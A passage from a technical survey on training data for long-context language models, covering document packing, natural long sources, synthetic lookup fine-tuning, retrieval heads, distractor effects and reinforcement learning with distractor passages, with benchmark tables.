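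Gao, Wu and colleagues compared this with other ways of joining the same short documents, again training Llama-3-8B on about 4 billion tokens at 128K. They tested the models on HELMET, which combines artificial lookup tasks with more realistic ones, and on RULER, which is entirely artificial. The scores are averages over test lengths from 8K to 128K.

| Training windows | HELMET recall | HELMET questions on long documents | RULER | Average of six scores |
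|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 62.3 | 29.0 | 76.7 | 52.9 |
| Order of Shi and colleagues | 64.0 | 28.2 | 69.1 | 50.4 |
| Quest, which groups documents by the queries they might answer | 69.1 | 33.8 | 76.6 | 55.3 |
| NExtLong | 82.6 | 37.3 | 81.5 | 62.6 |

The recall tasks ask the model to retrieve planted text or look up a value in a long list. The questions on long documents are about novels and film scripts, so they are the best test of transfer in this table. NExtLong scored 8.3 points higher on them than random packing, a much larger gain than SPLICE's on Qasper. The document order that Shi and colleagues found so useful at 8K did slightly worse than random packing here. This doesn't contradict their result, because another team implemented the ordering and trained on different text with about 1% as many tokens.

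Scores fell when the distractors were less similar to the chunk they followed, and when repeats of the chunk replaced them. The average was also lower when each chunk was placed randomly among its distractors (59.0) than when it always came first (62.6), although varied positions should make it harder to learn a shortcut. Gao, Wu and colleagues think that putting the chunk first creates longer dependencies.

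### Books and code repositories

Gao, Wettig and colleagues looked for the best natural sources of long text. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5 billion tokens at a context length of 64K tokens, with 60% long documents and 40% short ones, and fine-tuned it on short conversations before testing. Only the long documents differ between the rows below.

| Long documents | Recall | Learning from many examples | Questions on books | Average of six task types |
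|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 84.1 | 67.5 | 35.2 | 50.9 |
| Research papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 33.7 | 51.4 |
| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 34.7 | 52.3 |
| Books and repositories, half each | 96.0 | 73.9 | 35.7 | 54.6 |

Single code files are rarely long enough, so the researchers joined all the files of each repository into one document. This produced almost 99 billion tokens of long text, three times as many as the books in SlimPajama contain. A joined repository is still a natural input, because programmers wrote its files to work together. The researchers chose not to sort the files by dependency, because that would have put dependent files next to each other.

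Average performance on long tasks peaked when long documents made up 60% of the training data, while performance on short tasks fell steadily as their share grew. Models trained only on long documents got much worse at recall and at answering questions from retrieved documents after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that such a specialised model is a poor starting point for learning to follow ordinary instructions. The choice of short text also affected performance on long tasks. A varied mix that included encyclopedia articles, mathematics and question-and-answer posts gave an average of 54.6, compared with 52.0 to 53.0 for three standard collections.

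Training on texts longer than those in the test also helped. A model already trained at 64K did better on 64K tests after another 4 billion tokens at 512K than after the same amount at 64K, scoring 32.9 instead of 28.0 on re-ranking. Gao, Wettig and colleagues suggest that a longer document has more places where a dependency over a given distance can occur. A 512K text has about 448,000 pairs of tokens exactly 64K apart, while eight separate 64K texts have none. Packing short documents into a 512K text creates the same number of pairs, but the two tokens in a pair hardly ever depend on each other.

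### Why needle tests mislead

An earlier team had chosen its training data using only perplexity and needle tests. Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on that team's data mix. The resulting model passed the needle test perfectly, but so did two versions of Llama 3.1, so the test couldn't show which data were better. On re-ranking, the model scored 23.1, while the Llama 3.1 models scored 37.0 and 49.2.

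Models with similar recall scores can also differ on harder lookup tasks. With equal training, the earlier mix and the new one scored 95.8 and 96.0 on recall, but 23.1 and 29.4 on re-ranking. Choosing long documents by recall would also mean using only code repositories, which gave the lowest score of all the sources for learning from examples. Perplexity was no better as a guide, because it kept improving as the share of long documents rose to 100%, well past the point where task scores fell.

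SPLICE's perfect score on the needle-in-a-haystack test shows that its model can find a planted sentence anywhere in 32K tokens, which the randomly packed model couldn't do. The small gains on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, are better evidence of how the model would handle a real paper.

### Joined and natural text at equal token counts

Gao, Wu and colleagues conclude that joined short documents can match or surpass natural long ones. They base this on a model with a 512K window that averaged 65.8 on the same tests as before, compared with 60.3 for ProLong, the final model of Gao, Wettig and colleagues. But according to their training settings, this model started from an earlier version of ProLong that had already been trained at 64K on books and code repositories. The result shows that NExtLong works well as a later stage of training, but not that it can replace natural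 long documents.

Staniszewski and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a small scale. They trained models with 270 million parameters on 1 billion tokens with a context length of 32K, using half ordinary text and half C code. The code files were either in random order, grouped by repository and folder, or chained together by SPLICE. Average perplexity on long code files and research papers was 3.23 for random order, 3.12 for repository grouping and 3.10 for SPLICE. SPLICE's automatic search for similar files was thus as useful as the order in which programmers had kept them. Joining random files from the same programming language gave no improvement. Because the comparison measured perplexity in small models, it isn't clear whether larger models would do equally well on actual tasks.

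Jia, Zhou and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on NExtLong, ran the most direct test at full length in *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 6 billion tokens at 128K, using either packed documents or randomly chosen natural documents of at least 128K tokens. The two models scored about the same on 8K tests, but the gap grew with length, and at 128K the model trained on natural documents was ahead by about 2.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER. Each model was trained only once, and the comparison did not include NExtLong. Long documents also tend to be of different kinds from short ones, so continuity may not explain the whole gap. A stricter control would be to cut the same long documents into pieces and shuffle the pieces between windows.

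The choice of natural documents mattered at least as much. Jia and colleagues had a model score each token twice, once with a lot of the earlier text and once with only a little. A token counted as key if the longer text made it much easier to predict. Keeping only documents in which more than 5% of tokens were key raised the HELMET average from 51.1 to 55.6 and the RULER average from 78.0 to 81.3, over three training runs. Selecting documents by perplexity, by how well they compress, or by a language model's judgement did no better than choosing at random.

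A text can evidently be long without requiring a model to use much distant context. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) says that in natural text, too, nearby words are often enough to predict the next one, so Qwen's developers added artificial tasks with long-range dependencies. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, the team behind SmolLM3, another open model, found that adding more books, repositories and long web pages brought no further gain on RULER or HELMET.

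Selecting natural documents and spreading out short ones also seem to improve largely the same skill. At 128K, Jia and colleagues' selection method raised recall from 62.8 to 83.5, but it changed scores on questions about long documents by no more than 1.1 points at any length. NExtLong improved scores on such questions, but only in comparison with other packed data. Training one model on NExtLong's windows and another on equally many tokens of selected natural documents, then testing both on questions about whole books, would show whether natural long text still has an advantage.

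## Language models fine-tuned to look up planted facts

Unlike pretraining text, a fine-tuning example can include a question that shows the model which earlier passage to use. The easiest examples to produce contain no prose. A program generates a long list of random numbers, a question about one of them, and the correct answer. Two 2025 studies trained models on such lists and then tested them on questions about Wikipedia passages. The first found that the lists worked better than training on the questions themselves, while the second found that the lists hardly helped and that real questions worked far better. Much of the conflict probably comes from the distractors, which were unrelated to the question in the first study's main test but related to it in the second.

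### Needles and the 20-document task

Both studies build on needle tests, in which a model must find a sentence planted in a longer text. In the best-known one, from 2023, the planted sentence might recommend eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, while the text around it is about something else. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) notes that the needle stands out because it is clearly irrelevant to the rest of the passage. This mismatch is an artifact of how the test is built. A model could find the needle by looking for the sentence that doesn't fit, but that method would be useless in a contract where every clause is about the same deal.

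*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that recent models have largely saturated the plain needle test but still rely heavily on matching words and do much worse when many relevant pieces are scattered through the text. Newer tests are harder to pass by spotting a sentence that looks out of place. For example, MRCR v2, described in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), repeats the same request several times in a long conversation and asks for the reply to one particular occurrence.

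The 20-document task comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It uses 2,655 real Google queries that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. Each input contains a query, the paragraph with the answer, and 19 distractors of at most 100 tokens each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of queries correctly when the answer was in the first document, 53.8% when it was in the tenth, and 63.2% when it was in the last. It answered 56.1% correctly without any documents, so the documents did not improve its accuracy when the answer was in the tenth.

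The task has two versions. In the standard one, the distractors are the passages that a search system finds most relevant to the query among those that don't contain the answer. A question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, for instance, comes with passages about other physicists and laureates. In the other version, the distractors are random Wikipedia passages. Liu, Lin and colleagues point out that a simple rule, such as choosing the passage that shares the most words with the question, can often find the answer among random distractors. All their models did better in this version, although the position of the answer still mattered.

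Both versions are composite inputs, but the related one is closer to natural use because people often give a model a set of search results.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested pure lookup, using random identifiers paired with random values. Putting the question both before and after the data made lookup nearly perfect but hardly changed the pattern of results on document questions. This was an early sign that looking up an identifier and finding a relevant passage are partly different skills.

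### Training on lists of numbers

Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, made lookup into a training task. A shortened example with invented numbers looks like this:

- Dictionary 1: {381: 702, 4410: 936}
- Dictionary 2: {1207: 5518, 264: 8093}
- Dictionary 3: {5926: 147, 713: 3360}

The model has to give the value of key 264 and the dictionary that contains it, so the correct answer is 8093 in Dictionary 2. Each actual training example had 85 dictionaries with three or four keys each, or about 4,000 tokens in total. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 350 of these examples. They contained about 1.4 million tokens, compared with billions in the pretraining experiments with joined documents.

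GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this task with about 99% accuracy, so it was fine-tuned on 150 harder examples. In these, each key is a group of numbers, and the question lists three numbers from one key in a different order. Other keys contain some of those three numbers but never all of them, so a partial match leads to a wrong answer.

The main test was the 20-document task with unrelated distractors, with 200 questions for each answer position. When the answer was in the tenth document, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 10.5 percentage points, or about 21 more correct answers, and its drop in accuracy for answers in the middle of the input largely disappeared. Mistral 7B improved at every position.

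The researchers also trained both models on the 20-document task, with about the same number of tokens. This worked less well than training on the number lists, and Mistral 7B did much worse than before when the answer was in the first document. The comparison used only a small amount of training, so models might still learn more from real questions with longer training. The benchmark's answers are also only one or two words long, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had expanded them into sentences for training.

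Training on the number lists also improved results on FLenQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require finding and combining facts from two sentences in a text of up to 3,000 tokens. A newer version of Mistral 7B, trained on lists of up to 24,000 tokens and tested with 120 documents instead of 20, also improved clearly.

### The answer template

Some of the training prompts told the model how to word its answer, with blanks for the value and the dictionary. These prompts worked better on both tests. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for every answer token it fails to predict, including tokens that only affect the wording. A model that would correctly answer "Dictionary 2 has key 264 with the value 8093" gets a high loss if the training answer is worded differently.

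Suppose the answer has ten tokens of wording and one for the value, and the model gives the correct value a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If it gives each wording token a probability of 60%, the wording adds 5.1 to the loss, so 88% of the total is unrelated to lookup. If a template raises the probability of each wording token to 99%, the wording adds 0.1, or about 13% of the total, so most of the training goes into finding the value. Xiong and colleagues measured the loss on each token and found this pattern.

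When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its reasoning on FLenQA, it did worse than before training if it was trained without the template, but better if it was trained with it. The vision-language models trained on ReSynth had the same problem more severely, because supervised fine-tuning taught them reply formats that scored zero on another test.

### Effects on other abilities

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage other skills. The next table shows how Mistral 7B scored on general benchmarks after training on different datasets with roughly equal numbers of tokens. MMLU contains exam questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test factual knowledge. MultidocQA and IN2 are collections of questions about long inputs, made by two other teams.

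| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 34.7 | 47.6 | 11.6 |
| Number lists with template | 53.4 | 34.3 | 47.7 | 12.0 |
| 20-document task | 52.9 | 34.7 | 44.8 | 7.6 |
| MultidocQA | 53.2 | 33.3 | 45.2 | 8.7 |
| IN2 | 53.5 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 |
| Needle test | 52.8 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 4.9 |

The number lists left all four scores almost unchanged, while every other kind of data lowered the two factual scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores also changed little after training with the template, falling from 68.1 to 67.8 on MMLU and from 72.3 to 71.7 on GSM8K. Some of the other data sets beat the number lists on the 20-document task or on FLenQA, so part of the lists' advantage is that they do less harm.

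Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make facts up, and that lists of numbers contain no facts. Alternatively, the other data may teach a model to expect the supplied text to answer ordinary questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a related problem in which a model relied too heavily on the documents it received because its synthetic long-context data consisted only of questions about documents. Number lists may avoid this because they don't look like ordinary questions. The published results fit both explanations.

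The paper also reports that training on the lists did not significantly improve Mistral 7B on the 20-document task when the distractors were related to the question. Accuracy was roughly 35% to 60% with these distractors, compared with about 72% to 86% with unrelated ones. The plots for this test show only Mistral 7B, whose training lists had no partly matching keys. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been the more interesting model to test because it had trained on partly matching keys, which is closer to the problem that related passages pose.

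### Real and synthetic data at 32,000 tokens

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, tried to find out which properties of artificial training data matter. They adjusted the position encoding of Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B so that the models could take 32,000 tokens, then fine-tuned their attention layers on one of three tasks:

- **Document questions.** This is the 20-document task, extended with more passages that a search system retrieved for the question. The training sets had 1,400 examples.
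- **MuSiQue.** Each question needs three facts from different paragraphs. The researchers padded the input with repeated filler sentences about green grass and blue sky. The training sets had 400 examples.
- **Citation.** The model gets ten documents and a statement, and has to name the two documents that support it. The training sets again had 400 examples.

For each task, the researchers made synthetic versions, varying the needle and its surroundings separately. In the first two tasks, a realistic needle keeps the real names, while a simplified one replaces them with four-character codes. The surroundings are either varied text from a language model or repeated filler. In the citation task, a simplified needle is a shortened statement, and varied surroundings are other statements on the same topic.

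A symbolic version uses no ordinary language. For document questions, it is the same number-list task that Xiong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. For MuSiQue, the model follows a chain of lookups from one dictionary to the next. For citation, it finds the two lists that contain a given code.

The table shows Llama 3's F1 scores on the real tasks. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it includes) on a scale from 0 to 1.

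| Training data | Document questions | MuSiQue | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Simplified needle, filler | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Simplified needle, varied surroundings | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Realistic needle, filler | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Realistic needle, varied surroundings | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

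Fine-tuning on real data gave the best score on every task. The best synthetic version scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on citation and MuSiQue, but 0.34 lower on document questions. Some of the improvement over the model without fine-tuning may have little to do with lookup, because that model had never been trained on inputs this long.

No single way of making the data was best for all three tasks, and more realism sometimes hurt. Training on the most realistic synthetic version of the document questions gave a lower score than no training. On the other two tasks, training worked best when the text surrounding the planted facts resembled the test inputs. MuSiQue's test inputs contain filler, and training with filler worked better for both kinds of needle. The documents in the citation task share a topic, and surrounding text made of other statements on the same topic worked better. This looks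 like an ordinary domain gap, although the results on document questions don't fit the pattern.

Real document questions keep their advantage over synthetic ones even when they cover only one type of question. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 only on real questions that ask "who", about a third of the full set, it scored 0.65 on the complete test, compared with the best synthetic score of 0.49.

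### Retrieval heads

To explain these differences, the researchers looked at the models' attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from those with the most weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, had found that a small number of heads do most of the copying in a needle test. They call these retrieval heads and give each head a score:

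retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g is the set of tokens the head copies. A head copies a token if it puts its greatest weight on that token in the needle when the model writes the same token. If the head copies nine of the needle's ten tokens, its score is 0.9.

About 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, made every tested model fail most needle tests, while switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. Switching off retrieval heads also lowered performance on questions about recent news articles.

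Most of these heads exist before any long-context training. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared several models with versions that other developers had trained further, including one whose context was extended from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens. The heads' scores before and after this training correlated at more than 0.8. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that one design had an average of four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after continued pretraining, and that all the original ones remained. This may be why training on a few hundred lists of numbers can affect reading, since it only has to adjust heads that already work.

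Zhao and colleagues counted every head with a score above zero. On MuSiQue, Llama 3 had 129 of these heads after training on real data and 112 after training on the best synthetic version. For each synthetic version, they calculated the share of the real-data heads that it also activated and compared this share with the model's score on the real task. For citation, where the answer is only a document number, they instead counted heads that attend to the supporting statement. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that both measures rank the synthetic versions in the same order.

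| Task | Llama 3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| MuSiQue | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Citation | 1.00 | 0.82 |

For Llama 3, overlap with the real-data heads predicts performance well on citation and fairly well on MuSiQue, though each correlation rests on fewer than ten training sets. It barely predicts performance on document questions, the task on which the two studies disagree. Llama 3 scored 0.49 after training on simplified needles with varied surroundings, which activated 80% of the real-data heads, but 0.65 after training on real "who" questions, which activated only 63%. The researchers report that performance is more closely related to similarity in the strength of the head scores than to which heads are active, but models with equally similar heads still had very different results.

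The score can also miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, because it counts only literal copying (*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, 2025). Those may be the heads that matter most when all the passages share the question's vocabulary.

### Replacing the output of selected heads

If synthetic data activate many of the right heads, the models may still not have learned to use them well. Zhao and colleagues tested this by patching. They ran the same input through a model trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data, and replaced the output of some heads in the synthetic-data model with the output from the other. They did this for heads that both models use for retrieval, for heads that only the real-data model uses, and for random heads. These are some of the results for Llama 3:

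| Task and training data | Before | Shared heads | Real-data heads only | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions, symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Document questions, simplified needle, varied surroundings | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Document questions, realistic needle, filler | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue, symbolic | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Citation, symbolic | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

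In the first row, replacing the output of 71 shared heads closed most of the gap between the number lists and real data. This suggests that training on the lists activated useful heads but did not teach the model to use them properly on real text. The researchers suggest that training also changes the earlier layers, so the heads learn to work with signals that real passages don't produce.

Other rows are less convincing. In the third, patching random heads helped most, and on MuSiQue it helped almost as much as patching the shared ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model instead of only its attention layers, patching the shared heads lowered the number-list model's score on document questions from 0.46 to 0.33. Across all tasks in that experiment, patching heads used only by the real-data model gave the best result slightly more often than patching shared heads. Patching therefore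 shows that these heads can affect the answer, but not that poor use of the shared heads is the main weakness of synthetic data.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues note that their result on document questions contradicts the earlier one from Xiong and colleagues, who worked with 4,000 tokens instead of 32,000 and used fewer training examples.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse on longer inputs even when they can retrieve everything they need. But this would affect models trained on either kind of data, and it doesn't explain why real data would give better results at one length and worse results at another. The number lists also still helped at 24,000 tokens, which isn't far from 32,000.

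A related difference, whether inputs exceed the length a model was designed for, may matter more. The 2024 version of *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* reports limiting prompts to about 3,900 tokens to fit Mistral's attention window of 4,096. The newer Mistral model, tested at 24,000 tokens, was built for 32,000. The paper's models therefore never had to handle inputs longer than they were designed for, whereas Zhao and colleagues extended theirs to four times the original length, a task for which real text may be better practice.

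The number of examples is a weaker explanation. Zhao and colleagues used 1,400 document questions, and real data may need more examples than number lists do before it helps. But they used only 400 examples for MuSiQue and citation, close to the 350 in the earlier study, and real data still beat the symbolic versions by 0.13 and 0.27. However, each of their examples was about eight times as long as those in the earlier study, so their models saw far more text.

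Differences in scoring may also contribute to the gap. Xiong and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it, while F1 penalises extra words. If the right answer is "Rocinante" and a model writes "The horse is called Rocinante", the first method gives full marks and F1 gives 0.33. Training on real questions teaches a model to give short answers, which would raise its F1 even if it doesn't find more passages than before. But the prompts asked for the answer alone, so scoring probably explains only a small part of the gap.

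The type of distractor best explains the results, though this is an inference from comparing the two papers, and neither team tested it directly. Zhao and colleagues lengthened their document questions with retrieved passages related to the question, and Llama 3 improved only from 0.45 to 0.48 after training on number lists. Xiong and colleagues similarly found no significant gain from number lists when the distractors were related to the question, even at 4,000 tokens.

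The type of distractor could also explain why real data did so poorly in the earlier study. With unrelated distractors, the answer is usually in the passage that shares the most words with the question. A model can already match words to some extent, and number lists give it clean practice at finding an exact match anywhere in the input. Real questions with unrelated distractors would teach the same matching less efficiently. With related distractors, many passages share words with the question, so matching fails and the model has to work out which passage answers it, a skill that number lists don't train.

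Two results fit this account less well. In the citation task, the documents share a topic, yet symbolic training still raised Llama 3's score from 0.40 to 0.54, though some of that gain may come from learning to cite in the required form. The most realistic synthetic document questions gave the worst score, even though they came from paraphrases of the original passages and so may have included related distractors. Related distractors alone are probably not enough if the rest of the example is poor.

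Researchers could distinguish between these explanations directly by training three models, one on number lists, one on real questions with unrelated distractors, and one on real questions with related distractors. They would then test all three with both kinds of distractor, at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, using the same scoring.

### How related distractors compete for attention

Related distractors are harder than unrelated ones for newer models too, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In the MUDDLE test by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the source document alone, 76.7% with two unrelated documents added, and 73.7% with two related ones added.

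The effect can be much larger when the context is full of short passages. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled 128,000-token inputs with varying proportions of related passages and either filler or random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell steeply as the related share of the distractors rose from zero to 10%, and much more slowly after that. For one model on Natural Questions, that first 10% caused 58% of the total drop.

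Their explanation follows from how attention works. A head's weights always add up to 1, so the passages compete for them. If p is the share of distractors that are related, the weight on the passage with the answer is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

where a is the total pull that the distractors would have if they were all unrelated, b is their pull if they were all related, and c is the pull of everything else, all relative to the answer passage. Suppose there are 100 distractors, an unrelated one has a thousandth of the answer passage's pull, and a related one has 30% of it. Then a is 0.1 and b is 30. Ignoring c, the answer passage gets 91% of the attention when no distractor is related, 24% when ten are, and 3% when all are. About three quarters of the loss comes from the first ten.

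The formula also suggests why number lists don't help in this setting. In the simple version of the lists, only one key matches, so a model can succeed by giving very little weight to everything that clearly doesn't match, which lowers a. Handling related passages requires a lower b, and lowering b takes practice at rejecting passages that nearly match. When Gao, Wu and colleagues spread documents across long windows in pretraining, distractors similar to the original text also worked best.

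Filtering the input helps only partly. Gao, Chen and Huang found that removing some of the related passages helped mainly because it shortened the input, and that accuracy recovered substantially only when almost none of those passages were left.

### Closer to real documents

Training on the hard task itself doesn't always solve the problem either. *Ref-Long* (2025) tests whether models can tell which documents refer to a given item. In that paper, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 500 constructed examples of 8,000 tokens each improved its results on easy cases, but the model still did poorly on longer and harder ones.

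Invented text can work better if the model has to read it. *LongZero* (2026) used reinforcement learning on documents about fictional worlds, which also raised scores on questions about real Wikipedia subjects. The training included finding one exact item among many similar ones and combining facts from several documents, which number lists don't require.

Another approach alters real documents. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) argues that generated texts are logically simpler and more uniform than real ones, but that a model may have memorized real ones during pretraining. Its method changes public documents so that memorized answers are no longer right, and keeps a question only if the model does better with the document than without it. The altered documents keep most of the natural relations between their parts, including the passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

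## Language models trained to answer questions among added distractor documents

Real questions can give a model practice with related passages, which lists of random numbers don't, but most question datasets supply only a few short passages with each question. Researchers therefore lengthen the input with other passages, usually from Wikipedia. People wrote the question, the answer and the passages, so only the combination is artificial.

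Suppose the question is who taught the composer of a certain opera. One passage names the composer, and another, a short biography, names the composer's teacher. A program adds a hundred other passages, shuffles them all and numbers them. The model should find the composer, then the biography, then the teacher. But if the added passages are about rivers and football clubs, only one passage mentions a teacher, and the model can give that name without identifying the composer. Adding biographies of other composers removes this shortcut, because many passages then name a teacher.

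Other shortcuts lie in the question's wording, and distractors can't remove them. Molfese, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for In-Context Retrieval*, give an example from HotpotQA that asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Answering should take two steps, because one passage links the family to the Oberoi Group and another gives the group's location. But the second passage contains both "Oberoi" and "head office", so a model that searches for those words finds Delhi without using the first passage. A distractor about Taj Hotels in Mumbai can't mislead that model because it doesn't contain "Oberoi".

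Models can also answer from memory. Given no passages, the model in that study correctly answered 27.0% of HotpotQA questions and 56.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

### Reinforcement learning with retrieved distractors

Molfese and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and a similar collection, 2WikiMultihopQA. A search model found related Wikipedia passages, and a program shuffled these together with the source passages into inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Some of the retrieved passages also contained useful facts, and once the researchers identified these, the average number of relevant passages per question rose from two to about four.

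They used 28,500 such examples to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with 7 billion parameters that accepts up to a million tokens. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each question, five in this case, and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of the five answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer gets an A of +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Several of the teams described below therefore discard questions that a model always or never answers correctly.

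The simplest reward checks only the final answer. Three others also reward the model for citing the relevant passages. One of these rewards citations alone, another adds the full text of the passages, and the third adds short quotations instead. In the last version of the reward, a language model scores the reasoning and its use of the passages. The test inputs in the next table also consist of a question and retrieved passages, and are 4,000 to 128,000 tokens long.

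| Training | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 69.6 |
| None, but told which passages are relevant | 72.2 | 70.7 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.4 | 40.3 | 76.1 | 55.9 |
| Reward for the answer | 81.1 | 67.7 | 92.1 | 80.3 |
| Answer and passage numbers | 75.2 | 65.5 | 91.0 | 77.2 |
| Answer, numbers and full text | 67.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 | 70.2 |
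| Answer, numbers and quotations | 74.1 | 59.1 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Answer and judged reasoning | 70.6 | 72.8 | 92.3 | 78.6 |

The simplest reward worked best on average, and its advantage lasted beyond the training length. At 128,000 tokens, it raised the HotpotQA score from 52.3 to 74.3.

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, even on HotpotQA, which supplied part of the training data. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned model scored 40.3 with the passages, not far above the original model's 32.5 without them. It may have done worse because it had learned to give just a short answer without first working through the passages. The scoring may also add to the drop, because replies are checked for the right words anywhere in the text, which favours longer replies.

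### From retrieved passages to whole documents

Molfese and colleagues then tested the reinforcement learning models on long documents that belong together, including whole books from the ∞Bench benchmark, the real documents of LongBench-v2, and the company reports from *Leave No Document Behind*. They did not run the supervised model on these tests.

| Training | Books, multiple choice | Books, open questions | Books, summaries | LongBench-v2 | Company reports | Average |
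|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 49.9 | 43.0 |
| Reward for the answer | 70.3 | 38.2 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Answer and judged reasoning | 72.5 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| None, with only retrieved parts as input | 78.6 | 29.3 | 25.1 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

The model trained with the answer-only reward gained 10.7 points on the assembled inputs and 2.2 on these documents, so about a fifth of the gain transferred. The two large gains came from different models. Scores on open questions about books, which, like the training questions, ask for short answers, improved most with the answer-only reward. Scores on company reports improved most with judged reasoning, but a language model also scores that test, partly on the quality of the reasoning. Some of the 8.9-point gain may therefore come from writing in a way that such judges score highly,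 though the answer-only model also gained 5.4 points without any reward from a judge.

Molfese and colleagues attribute the missing gains to training that rewards finding a few isolated facts, whereas summaries and similar tasks require combining information from a whole document. The last row of the table supports this for summaries, since the original model scored 6.1 points lower when given only retrieved parts of the book, up to 32,000 tokens. But the same selection raised the multiple-choice scores by 6 to 7 points, so many of those questions depend on a few passages and should have suited a model trained to find them. Perhaps the trained model had learned to pick out a Wikipedia passage among others on related subjects, which is easier than finding the right scene in a novel where the same characters appear throughout.

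The training also hardly changed which passages the models attended to. The researchers ranked the passages by the attention they received and compared this ranking with their true relevance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the original model scored 83.4 and the trained ones 83.6 to 84.1, and higher scores did not go with better answers. The researchers conclude that the models got better at using what they already attended to and at resisting noise. This fits with the answer-only model beating the original model even when the original was told which passages were relevant. The models may also have become better at reasoning or at wording their answers, which would help with any input.

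### Training that ignores the long text

Zhu, Chen and colleagues showed in *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) that supervised fine-tuning on long inputs can succeed. To check whether the long texts matter, they trained one model on questions with the accompanying texts and another on the same questions and answers without the texts. If both do equally well, the first model learned nothing from the texts.

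Developers had earlier made training data by asking a language model to write a question and answer about an existing long text. Zhu and colleagues made such data with GPT-4o-mini and found that including the texts brought no further improvement over training on the questions and answers alone. Training on long natural inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them.

Their own method works in the opposite direction, starting from questions and answers written by human annotators. For each answer, GPT-4o-mini writes a background text of about 2,000 words that leads to it. A program then joins ten of these texts into one input. The table shows F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B, and the average also includes five other tests. Every model's training also included 515,000 ordinary conversations.

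| Additional training data | NarrativeQA | Qasper | HotpotQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| 1,600 written questions about existing texts | 24.4 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,600 written texts for existing questions | 32.7 | 45.3 | 59.7 | 38.6 |

The existing questions came from the training sets of the same eight tests, so the model could also learn the expected style of answer, which strongly affects F1. But this doesn't explain the whole gain, because training on the same questions without the written texts gave lower scores. There is little evidence from outside those eight tests. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, the score rose from 71.43 to 76.19, which is consistent with an increase from 15 to 16 right answers out of 21.

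The ordinary conversations in the training data may explain why supervised fine-tuning worked here but failed for Molfese and colleagues, whose training data included no ordinary questions. The training data in the ReSynth study also included none.

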